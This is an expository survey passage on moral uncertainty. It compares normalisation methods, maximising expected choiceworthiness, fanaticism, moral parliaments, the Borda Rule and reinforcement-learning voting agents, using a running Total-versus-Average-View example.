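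This approach fits the content of the theories, but it works only if they share some, and not all do. Even when they do, the shared content may give more than one exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length in years. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is then worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Extending one from 64 years to 73 is still worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. In both cases, extending two such lives is twice as good as extending one on either theory. Matching the theories on the shorter lives gives a rate of 9 utilitarian units to 1 prioritarian unit, while matching them on the longer lives gives about 16.5 to 1.

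The Total and Average Views have the same problem. If one extra unit of well-being for everyone counts equally on both views, the exchange rate *k* equals the number of people, so someone has to choose a reference population. With the four people of A, *k* is 4 and B wins; with the eight people of C, *k* is 8 and C wins; and with the sixteen people of B, *k* is 16 and A wins.

Matching theories on the goods they share can also lead to a contradiction when three theories form a loop. Suppose one theory values a unit of pleasure and a unit of knowledge equally, a second values knowledge and beauty equally, and a third values a unit of beauty as much as two of pleasure. If each pair of theories gives the good they share the same value, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. The philosopher Christian Tarsney replies that a shared good should have the same value on each theory unless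 the person has a belief that explains the difference. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes the comparisons the method was supposed to justify.

### Giving every theory the same spread

Structural methods use only the pattern of the numbers a theory assigns to options, so they apply even to theories with nothing in common. Range normalisation rescales theories so that they all have the same gap between their best and worst options. Variance normalisation rescales them so that they all have the same variance, the average squared distance of a theory's numbers from their mean.

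For A, B and C, the totals span 200 and the averages span 25, so range normalisation multiplies the averages by 8. Variance normalisation does the same, because C lies 60% of the way from the worst option to the best on both views. At even credences, *k* is therefore 8 and C wins. If all three populations grow a thousandfold, both methods raise *k* to 8,000 and C still wins. Recalculating the rate for each choice prevents the kind of swamping in Eckersley's footnote, where a rate that suited a small population failed for a large one.

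But the rate now depends on the option set. Adding E, the thousand lives at 1, widens the spread of the totals more than that of the averages, and variance normalisation raises *k* to about 16.7. A then scores 1,036, E 1,017, C 989 and B 818, so A replaces C as the winner, even though nobody chooses E. Range normalisation gives a *k* of about 16.3 and an exact tie between A and E, since each is best on one view and worst on the other.

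*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) calls methods of this sort "narrow" because they normalise using only the options in a single choice. It proves that every narrow method can lead someone to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The table shows how three theories might rank these options.

| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
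|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Z | Y | X |
| 30% | X | Z | Y |
| 30% | Y | X | Z |

When only two options are available, a narrow method makes the gap between the options the same size for every theory, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. Y therefore beats X with 70% of the credence, Z beats Y with 70%, and X beats Z with 60%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a "broad" method, which normalises across all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely each choice was before the person had any evidence. This removes the circles and also allows some choices to matter more than others under a given theory. It is much harder to use, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows the spread of value across all possible options. For the Total and Average Views, the result also depends on the reference population again. If nearly all the options someone might face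 involve about eight billion people, the totals are roughly eight billion times as spread out as the averages, so the rate is about eight billion and A wins.

### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that range normalisation favours theories that sort options into just two groups. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. Range normalisation gives the two theories equal ranges, so one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. Saving her family covers only a tiny part of the utilitarian range, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

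They propose instead that equally probable theories should have "equal say", meaning equal influence over decisions, and give two arguments that this leads to variance normalization.

The first argument is geometric. With three options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on the decision, and all such theories lie on one straight line. A theory's distance from that line can measure its influence. The ordinary distance is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For A, B and C, the distance is about 142 for the totals and 17.8 for the averages, a ratio of 8. This argument depends on the choice of distance. Measuring distance by the largest difference on any single coordinate gives range normalisation instead, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit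 that the ordinary distance isn't obviously right.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose someone's credence in a theory rises very slightly, and nothing is known about their other credences. The chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory's normalised scale, and so is the benefit of reversing it, by the theory's own standard. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. This makes the average expected benefit of extra credence the same for each theory when their average squared gaps, and hence their variances, are equal. If only the chance of changing the decision mattered, the rule would instead equalise the average gap. The proof assumes that, before any credences are known, every option is equally likely to rank highest.

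Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is the best structural measure because it is the only one both arguments can support. They don't claim to have shown that structural methods are better than other kinds.

The goal of equal say is open to dispute, because theories can't be victims of unfairness as people can, and some theories may simply hold that more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues argue this by comparing two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. If the best available option contains 100 humans and 800 animals, and each animal counts half as much as a human, that option is worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the other. Equalising the ranges shrinks the 500 to 100. The 100 humans are then worth only 20 on the theory that includes animals, so someone who came to care about animals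 would have to care less about people.

In another of their examples, a man gradually becomes a nihilist. He first stops valuing art, then other people's welfare, and finally his own happiness. It seems natural to say that he sees less and less value in the world. A structural method, however, keeps the total value the same until the last step by giving more value to whatever he still cares about. MacAskill and Ord, who also helped develop the argument for variance, therefore reject structural methods as an account of how theories really compare. Their book uses such a method as a fallback for theories that don't compare at all.

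### A universal scale, or a personal one

MacAskill and colleagues argue that theories already share a common scale. They compare choiceworthiness to mass. On one account of mass, objects have definite amounts of it, which explain why one object is heavier than another. Likewise, an option could have a definite amount of choiceworthiness on each theory. This contradicts the standard account, on which multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a constant changes nothing.

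MacAskill and colleagues' best evidence is the case of a woman who at first thinks her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, and later decides that everyone matters equally. She might adopt a theory on which her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did, or one on which strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did. Both theories rank every option identically, but disappointment would be a fitting response to the first and wonder to the second. MacAskill and colleagues call the second theory an "amplified" version of the first. If amplified theories exist, "the Average View" refers to many theories with different scales, and a person needs a credence in each one.

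That makes the exchange rate a meaningful moral question, but it doesn't tell us what the rate is. The authors advise dividing credence among the versions as people do for other moral questions, using intuitions about cases and general arguments. Some rates are less plausible than others, but the two envelopes problem can return. Suppose someone has even credence in the Total and Average Views, and thinks the rate between them is equally likely to be 1 or 16. If the doubt concerns only the Average View's scale, the expected rate is 8.5 and C wins. If it concerns only the Total View's scale, a unit of total well-being counts for 1 or 1/16, which averages about 0.53. The rate is then about 1.9, and B wins. On a universal scale, there is a fact about which description is right, but it is hard to see how anyone would discover it.

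Subjectivists avoid this difficulty by denying that there is a fact to discover. As Greaves and Ord describe the view, a rational person must settle on some way of comparing theories but may choose among many. Stefan Riedener has proved a supporting theorem, similar to those economists use to derive a person's utilities from their choices. For example, if someone with even credences regards A and C as equally good, their rate must be 12, and to be consistent they must use 12 elsewhere.

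A personal rate is always available, even for theories with nothing in common. But using one concedes the main point in Eckersley's exchange rate claim, because the rate comes from the person and not from the theories. Of two people with identical credences, one could choose B and the other C, and neither would be making a mistake. The method also can't help someone who doesn't yet know how to choose between A and C, because it derives the rate from that choice. MacAskill and colleagues raise a related objection to proposals that derive the comparison from what it is right to do under uncertainty. They argue that if it seems right to give to the poor because of a 20% credence that doing so is a strong duty, this is because people already judge the stakes to be higher if the duty exists.

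### Letting credences vary with the option

While the proposals so far adjust the scales, Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, adjust the credences. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a room containing scarce insulin or a room containing an unconscious patient. Estimating the insulin's value requires long-range predictions, which the robot's limited computing power makes unreliable. Szabo and Modgil think that theories relying on such predictions should then count for less. Since the reliability differs between the two rooms, they allow each option its own set of credences.

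They prove that MEC can then violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too. In their illustration, one theory assigns a value of 1 to saving the insulin and 0 to saving the patient, while the other assigns 4 and 3. Both rank saving the insulin higher. But the robot's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when it evaluates saving the insulin, and about 0.13 and 0.87 when it evaluates saving the patient. Saving the insulin scores 2.2 and saving the patient scores 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. The same violation can occur in the running case. With the numbers as they stand, if the credence in the Total View is 0.5 for C and 0.6 for D, C scores 180 and D scores about 203, although D is worse on both views.

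Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a university can admit a higher proportion of women than men in every department but a lower proportion overall, if more women apply to the departments that are hardest to enter. They conclude that violating weak Pareto may be acceptable when context matters.

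One reason to doubt that conclusion is that it depends on where the second theory sets its zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of that theory's numbers should not change the robot's choice, because their order and the difference between them stay the same. Yet the insulin would then score 1 and the patient 0, and the robot would save the insulin. An added constant cancels out if every option has the same credences, but it can decide the outcome if the credences vary, so this scheme needs the theories to share a zero point as well as an exchange rate.

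### The Total View in large populations

Greaves and Ord ask what MEC implies for population ethics, given any choice of scale. They consider theories that rank all outcomes completely and consistently, make ratios of value differences meaningful, and assign each outcome a value that doesn't depend on which outcome is actual. These include the Total and Average Views, Hurka's two variable value views, and two "person-affecting" views, one that counts only past and present people and one that counts only people who will exist whatever happens.

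Their main result is that the Total View eventually determines the choice in three kinds of case, as long as the person has some credence in it, however small, and the scale doesn't change with population size. The first is adding one person whose life is worth living but below average. As the population grows, the stakes of this choice shrink toward zero on every other theory on the list, just as they do on the Average View. The other two are choices about human extinction and about settling space. In these, the stakes on the Total View grow without limit as the possible future population grows, while any opposing preference on the other theories stays below some fixed size.

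A theory could escape only if its opposition also grew without limit. The "Reverse Total View", on which more well-being is worse, would escape, but nobody believes it. Greaves and Ord doubt that any plausible theory could escape, but they haven't proved that none could.

A limit result doesn't establish how large a population has to be, so they also try some rough numbers. They compare the Total View with a person-affecting view, assuming that a unit of well-being for an existing person has the same value on both.

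- **Extinction.** Humanity is expected to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice costs the equivalent of 7 million lives, and the expected gain is 700 million future lives. The net gain on the Total View is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Someone should therefore accept the sacrifice if their credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.
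- **Space settlement.** People give up 10% of their quality of life for a century in order to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The gain on the Total View is then about 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a relative credence of about one in 100 million is enough.

These ratios depend on matching the theories by content. Structural methods are designed to give theories equal influence, which makes it much harder for one to dominate. Greaves and Ord find that one theory can still dominate under some structural methods, but they leave open whether this would happen at realistic population sizes.

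The dominant theory isn't always the Total View itself. Critical-level views, which measure each life against a fixed level, also have stakes that grow without limit. Under MEC, credences in several of them merge into one. For example, take 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10, on the same scale. A life at well-being *w* then contributes

0.4 × *w* + 0.1 × (*w* − 10) = 0.5 × (*w* − 2).

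This is the same as 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of 2. The conclusions about extinction and space still hold if future lives are likely to be well above the merged level. They can reverse if those lives are likely to be mediocre, or if someone has a lot of credence in high critical levels.

The merged level also determines which version of the Repugnant Conclusion MEC implies. Suppose the other 50% of this person's credence is in the Average View, at a scale of 8. Then 569 lives at 3 can outrank A, but no number of lives at 1 can, because each one counts as a loss. In general, for any population, however large and happy, MEC ranks higher some larger population in which every life is barely above the merged critical level. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion. When the merged level is close to zero, it is practically the original Repugnant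 Conclusion.

Greaves and Ord offer some reasons to find the conclusion less troubling here than in a single theory. Most rivals to the Total View rank the happy population higher, but only by a limited amount, whereas the Total View ranks the huge population higher by an amount that grows without limit as that population grows. MEC is supposed to respond to such differences in stakes. That might explain how choosing the huge population could be right for someone who is uncertain, even if the Repugnant Conclusion is false. But Greaves and Ord still expect many people to reject MEC's conclusion. A different normalisation doesn't help, because the conclusion concerns populations of any size, and some population will always be large enough for the Total View to outweigh its rivals.

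### Fanaticism

A rule is fanatical if a theory with a tiny credence can control the decision by assigning it enormous stakes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value in both theories, MEC forbids a lie that would save billions of people.

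Theories with infinite stakes are a worse problem for MEC. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain that he should, but he has a little credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected value of lying is minus infinity. Doug should presumably also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Then both options have an expected value of minus infinity, and MEC cannot choose between them. Giving such theories zero credence would avoid the problem, but MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, since serious philosophers have held such views.

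MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. Someone might think, for example, that there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife. Nobody has a fully satisfactory way to handle such cases, and they expect that whatever works for factual uncertainty will also work for moral uncertainty. They also point out that high stakes are no reason to shrink a theory's scale. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but this was no reason to treat the end of the world as less bad.

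The comparison with facts is less reassuring than it might seem, because everyone can agree on how bad a burning atmosphere would be, while the infinite stakes in Doug's case depend on a choice of scale. MacAskill and colleagues note that the scale could be set by assuming that a lie is equally bad on both theories, instead of assuming that a life is equally valuable on both. Saving a life would then be almost worthless on the absolutist theory, and under MEC Doug should lie. They find this scale less natural, but suggest that Doug should give it some credence.

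Greaves and Ord distinguish cases that resemble buying insurance from cases that resemble "Pascal's mugging". In the latter, a stranger promises an enormous reward from secret powers in exchange for your wallet, and even a minuscule chance that the promise is true makes the trade look worthwhile. They think their results about extinction and space are closer to insurance, because an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View or its critical-level relatives, and because few people find it repugnant to prevent extinction. The Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion is closer to the mugging, because it follows from any credence above zero. They accept that this conclusion is a more plausible reason to reject MEC in its general form. But people don't stop insuring their homes because of Pascal's mugging, so Greaves and Ord think the conclusion supports only a limited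 change to MEC, for cases that combine very low probabilities with very high stakes.

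## Letting the theories vote

Under MEC, a theory with very little credence can determine a choice by assigning it enormous stakes. In an election, by contrast, a voter who cares a thousand times more than everyone else still has only one vote, so some philosophers have proposed treating ethical theories as voters. If a theory's voting strength depends only on the credence in it, multiplying its numbers by a million doesn't change the result, and an exchange rate may seem unnecessary.

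### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the best-known scheme of this kind in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). One of his examples is an action that raises total happiness by 5 units but lowers average happiness by 2, as creating a fairly happy person might. To decide whether to do it, a person imagines a parliament in which delegates represent each theory in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides.

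The bargaining lets a small party concede issues that matter little to it in return for support on those that matter most. For example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction. Bostrom described the parliament as a metaphor that seemed only roughly right.

In an ordinary majority vote, a party with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. A party with 60% of the seats then expects to lose 40% of the time, so it has a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which removes the risk of drawing an option that hardly anyone supported.

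Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the sketch into a fuller procedure, using a method they call proportional chances voting:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, such as one for every percentage point.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
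3. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that the lottery will follow.
4. The option with the most votes wins.

Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord point out that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that adds the welfare of vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. Under the most probable theory, she should choose the pie, which she would enjoy most. The clams have the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord nevertheless expect the parliament to choose the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, the all-animals delegates strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly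 opposes the curry. They admit that the example doesn't contain enough detail to prove this.

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament has two advantages over MEC. It doesn't require comparing an option's value on one theory with its value on another, since each delegate only has to know what their own theory recommends and how strongly. It also resists fanaticism, because a theory with 1% credence gets one seat in a hundred even if every issue is a matter of life and death according to that theory.

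### How the parliament chooses between A, B and C

In the running case, the Total View's delegates want B and the Average View's want A. Suppose each party has 50 of the 100 seats and each delegate cares only about the expected value of the result by their own theory. If they vote for their favourite options, the lottery has an expected total of 300 and an expected average of 37.5. C has a total of 320 and an average of 40, so both parties do better by agreeing to vote for C.

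C lies 60% of the way from the worst option to the best on both views, so a party prefers C to the lottery only if it has fewer than 60 seats. Both parties therefore accept C when the credence in the Total View is between 40% and 60%. MEC picks C over the same range if it multiplies the Average View's numbers by 8, as range normalisation does. Making all three populations a thousand times larger doesn't change the deal, so the parliament avoids the swamping in Eckersley's footnote.

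This range assumes that each party votes as a bloc. If the Total View has 70 seats, its delegates reject an agreement to make C the unanimous choice, because the lottery's expected total is 340. But 30 of them could each pair up with a delegate from the Average View and agree to both vote for C. The lottery would then give C a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. The expected total would rise to 352 and the expected average from 32.5 to 34, so both parties would gain, and C would win by 60 votes to 40. With these one-for-one deals, C wins whenever each party has more than 25 seats.

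The same credences can therefore lead to B or C, depending on how the delegates are allowed to negotiate. The Total View's delegates would also refuse these deals if they knew how the votes were really counted, because their 70 votes would be enough for B. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves complains more generally that Bostrom's description doesn't specify the bargaining or voting procedure, and fills the gap with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from economics.

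Adding E, the thousand lives at 1, makes compromise impossible. The Total View's delegates now want E, so the lottery is between E and A. C is better than this lottery on the Total View only if the Total View has less than 15% of the seats, and better on the Average View only if the Total View has more than about 20%. No division of seats meets both conditions. Smaller deals fail too, because on the Total View it takes nearly six switches from A to C to make up for one switch from E to C, and the Average View's delegates would agree to fewer than four. The larger party therefore gets its favourite, and the smaller party gets nothing. The imaginary lottery protects a minority only if the majority prefers some compromise to it.

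The parliament contains an exchange rate, although no delegate calculates one. Each delegate compares C with a lottery between the two parties' favourites, and every vote counts equally. Those favourites are also the best and worst options on each view, so the rate is the same as under range normalisation. It is 8 with A, B and C on the list, and about 16.3 with E. The number of seats and the extreme options replace the scale that someone had to supply for MEC.

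Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. They plot each option on a graph whose two axes show its value under each of two theories. MEC can never choose a moderate option that falls below the straight line joining the best option under each theory, and it chooses one above the line only for some weights. Newberry and Ord think at least some versions of the parliament could choose options below the line.

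Proportional chances voting can't do this in the running case if the delegates care only about expected value. A population of eight people at 35 has a total of 280 and falls below the line between A and B. With equal seats, the lottery has an expected total of 300 and an expected average of 37.5, so both parties would prefer the lottery. The parties would never both prefer an option below the line, because every lottery between A and B lies on the line, and no option below it is better than any of these lotteries on both views. To choose such an option, the delegates would have to dislike risk or follow some other procedure.

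### Theories that only rank options

Delegates can't compare a compromise with a lottery unless their theory indicates how far the compromise falls short of their favourite. But some theories may only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics is one of them. It treats murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't seem to make sense to ask which difference is larger.

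For theories like this, they recommend the Borda Rule. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The rule multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results.

They illustrate the rule with a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that acquitting him will cause a crowd to riot. The judge has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal third, 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in a theory based on duties, which ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. If each theory votes only for its top-ranked option, conviction wins, although theories with 65% of the credence rank it last. Under the Borda Rule, a retrial wins with a score of 0.68, against −0.08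 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

A retrial would also beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote. Many voting theorists prefer methods that always choose such an option when there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because raising the credence in a theory can make them choose an option that the theory ranks lower. In one of their cases, a military commander has credence in five theories, and a popular method of this type recommends a certain plan. After new arguments raise the commander's credence in one of the theories from 1/16 to 1/4, the method recommends a different plan, which that theory ranks lower than the first. Every method of this type can produce such a reversal, but the Borda Rule can't.

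In the running case, the Total View gives B a score of 2, C a score of 0 and A a score of −2, and the Average View gives the reverse. At equal credences, all three tie at zero. At any other credences, the more probable theory's top option wins, so C never wins outright. MacAskill and colleagues accept a tie of this kind. They regard the preference some people might have for the middle option as a form of risk aversion, which they don't build into MEC.

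Adding D, which is slightly worse than C on both views, breaks the tie.

| Option | Total View | Average View | Combined score at equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

C now wins at any credence in the Total View between one third and two thirds. With ten options like D on the list, it would win at any credence between about 8% and 92%. Whoever draws up the list could therefore get C chosen by adding inferior copies of it.

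Under the Borda Rule, adding a near-identical option, which voting theorists call a clone, can change the result. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example in which someone can stop a runaway train by flicking a switch. Flicking the switch wins if there is one way to do it. If the switch can go either left or right, and these count as two options, doing nothing wins instead.

They respond by giving each option a size, which they call a measure. An option's score becomes the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Splitting an option also splits its size, so if flicking the switch had a size of one third, flicking it left and flicking it right might have one sixth each. The scores then stay the same as before the split.

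This works for exact ties, but C and D aren't tied. Suppose A and B have sizes of one third each, and C and D have one sixth each. At equal credences, A and B still score zero, while C scores one sixth and wins. Shrinking D further reduces C's lead, but C still wins as long as D has any size. The sizes also affect the range of credences at which C wins. C won between 33% and 67% when all four options counted equally, but wins only between 37.5% and 62.5% with the new sizes. The Borda Rule therefore needs no exchange rate between the theories' units of value, but it does need sizes that neither theory provides.

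MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend the Borda Rule for theories that provide more than an ordering, because it ignores the extra information. For example, if an option is 90% of the way from the worst to the best on each of two opposed theories, its Borda score doesn't reflect how close it is to the top on both. For these theories they use variance normalisation, which they call "variance voting".

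### Cycles and the size of the agenda

With three theories, majority voting can produce the same sort of cycle as narrow normalisation, where X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. This is the Condorcet paradox, and Newberry and Ord consider it a major defect of the moral parliament.

Voting on issues separately can also lead to a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than an available alternative. Suppose each of three theories has a third of the delegates, who vote on three proposals one at a time. Each proposal is 1 unit better than doing nothing according to two of the theories and 3 units worse according to the third, which is a different theory each time. All three proposals pass by two to one. According to each theory, the three decisions together gain 2 units and lose 3, so rejecting all the proposals would have been better on every theory, however their units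 compare.

If the delegates vote on all three proposals together, they can agree to reject the whole package. Newberry and Ord therefore have to decide how much to put into a single vote. The problem disappears only if the parliament makes one decision covering every choice in a person's life, which no one could work out. Even 30 yes-or-no choices have more than a billion combinations. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and calling the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options. This is practical, but the verdict still depends on how someone divides up their decisions.

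They suggest that some such defect is almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argues that every way of dealing with uncertainty over facts is reckless about tiny chances of enormous value, is too timid about them, or gives inconsistent rankings across choices. MEC is reckless about them, and the parliament gives inconsistent rankings.

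### From votes back to expected choiceworthiness

In range voting, each delegate gives every option a score, and the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord observe that MEC is equivalent to a parliament that uses range voting and forbids negotiation and strategic voting. Multiplying a theory's scores by its number of delegates has the same effect as weighting its values by the credence in it.

Suppose each party has 50 delegates, who must give their worst option 0 and their best option 1. C gets 0.6 from every delegate and wins with 60 points, while A and B get 50 each. If the delegates instead write down the original totals and averages, B wins, because the totals are much larger than the averages. The first rule is range normalisation and the second is MEC with an exchange rate of 1, so choosing a rule for filling in the ballot also sets the disputed exchange rate.

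Delegates in a real election might exaggerate their preferences. If both parties gave C a score of 0 to help their favourites, A and B would tie. MacAskill and colleagues think this isn't a concern for moral uncertainty, because theories can't lie about their rankings, and someone who misreports what a theory recommends is only deceiving themselves. That reply works when a person fills in the ballots, but it doesn't cover a computer program that learns how to vote on a theory's behalf.

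### Agents trained to vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They gave the program a separate reward for each ethical theory, instead of the usual single reward, and tested two ways of combining them in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In that problem, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer people or stops it in some other way.

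In the first method, Nash voting, a separate learner votes for each theory. At every step, the learner casts votes for or against each action, and each vote uses up part of a fixed budget. The program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The learners train against each other, each trying to get the best results by its own theory's standards.

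The second method was variance voting. The program estimates how good each action is according to each theory, given what the program is likely to do later. It then divides these estimates by a measure of how much they typically vary for that theory, and adds up the results, weighted by the credences. The learners cannot vote strategically.

In the simplest world, the program could divert the trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, and the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counted only harm that the program caused. Under Nash voting, the program always followed the more probable theory, however many people were on the track. Both learners used all their votes on the one decision, since saving votes had no benefit. When the program faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten,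 the learners sometimes saved votes for it, and the size of the group began to affect the program's decisions.

Variance voting responded to the size of the group even with one trolley, because it averages the variation over all the situations the program encounters. If it had normalised each two-option choice separately, it would have treated every choice as equally important to both theories.

Ecoffet and Lehman then added a compromise. The program could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

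| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −(number on the track) |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor training artefacts, Nash voting never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. The theory with more credence could always impose its favourite option. The learners sometimes compromised if they had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that strategic voting partly caused the lack of compromise. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as the number of people on the track rose.

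A third test revealed a weakness in variance voting. The program could now trigger a "doomsday", which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory ever favoured it, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because it shrank the normalised gap between those two options more on the utilitarian theory than on the deontological one. In a single choice with five people on the track, the gap is the same size on both theories without doomsday, but adding doomsday makes the utilitarian gap only about an eighth as large as the deontological one. Diverting the trolley would then take about 89% credence in the utilitarian theory. E has a similar effect on A, B and C. Adding doomsday did not affect Nash voting.

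Removing options that are worse than another on every theory would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that this would work more generally. They proved that variance voting never picks an action if another one is better on every theory. They suspected, but did not prove, that Nash voting sometimes does. They explained the trade-off using Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. Nash voting was also often unstable in training. All the tests used very simple worlds with hand-written rewards, so they show how the voting rules behave but not whether a system could learn to recognise what matters morally in a realistic situation.

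### Software and recent research

Anyone can now run a moral parliament on a computer with the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities built for people deciding how to divide money between charitable projects (Shiller 2024). Users choose a set of worldviews, give each a number of delegates and select a method for combining their preferences. The voting methods count the delegates' preferences directly, without the negotiation that precedes the vote in Newberry and Ord's proposal.

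The developers used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible. They based the delegates roughly on a 2019 survey and gave about two thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarianism. Under MEC, the money went to shrimp welfare and AI projects, while ranked-choice voting favoured helping shrimp. Under approval voting, in which delegates can support as many options as they like, the money was spread across many causes. Rethink Priorities concluded that the choice of method matters a great deal and adds a further level of uncertainty.

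Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to the tool, explains the rules behind these results. In ranked-choice voting, the option with the fewest first-place votes drops out, and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. In the running case, C would drop out first because it has no first-place votes.

Under the tool's default setting for approval voting, a delegate approves any allocation worth at least 80% as much as their ideal one. By coincidence, C has exactly 80% of B's total and exactly 80% of A's average. With a threshold of 79%, every delegate would approve C and it would win, but at 81% none would approve it and the larger party's favourite would win. A percentage of the best option's value also depends on where a theory puts zero. Adding 1,000 to all the totals doesn't change the Total View, but A would then have 1,200 to B's 1,400, and the Total View's delegates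 would approve all three options. Approval voting by percentage therefore needs a threshold and a zero point from outside the theories.

The tool also needs an estimate of each project's "scale", meaning how much value it would create if it succeeded, according to a worldview that fully valued everything it did. One imaginary project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. With equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it does poorly under MEC and approval voting. If its scale is made ten times larger, MEC favours it, but approval voting still doesn't. For a set of public health examples, Rethink Priorities' *Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* assumed that all the projects had about the same scale, to focus on moral differences. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but using the tool on real projects would require estimating the scale of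 each one.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler return to the idea of delegates who debate, but propose using AI models to represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models would discuss motions and then vote, which gives each one a reason to propose something the others can accept. This negotiation could produce new options, as Newberry and Ord wanted, although its results would also depend on how well each model represents its theory.

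Some recent research avoids voting by ranking the theories in order of priority. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a higher-priority theory always overrides a lower one, no matter how much is at stake under the lower one, which amounts to an infinite exchange rate. If two theories have the same priority, the planner needs another way to choose between them. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines the moral judgements of several language models and finds only weak agreement among them about deontology and utilitarianism. It concludes that no method of aggregation can force agreement where there are no shared values.

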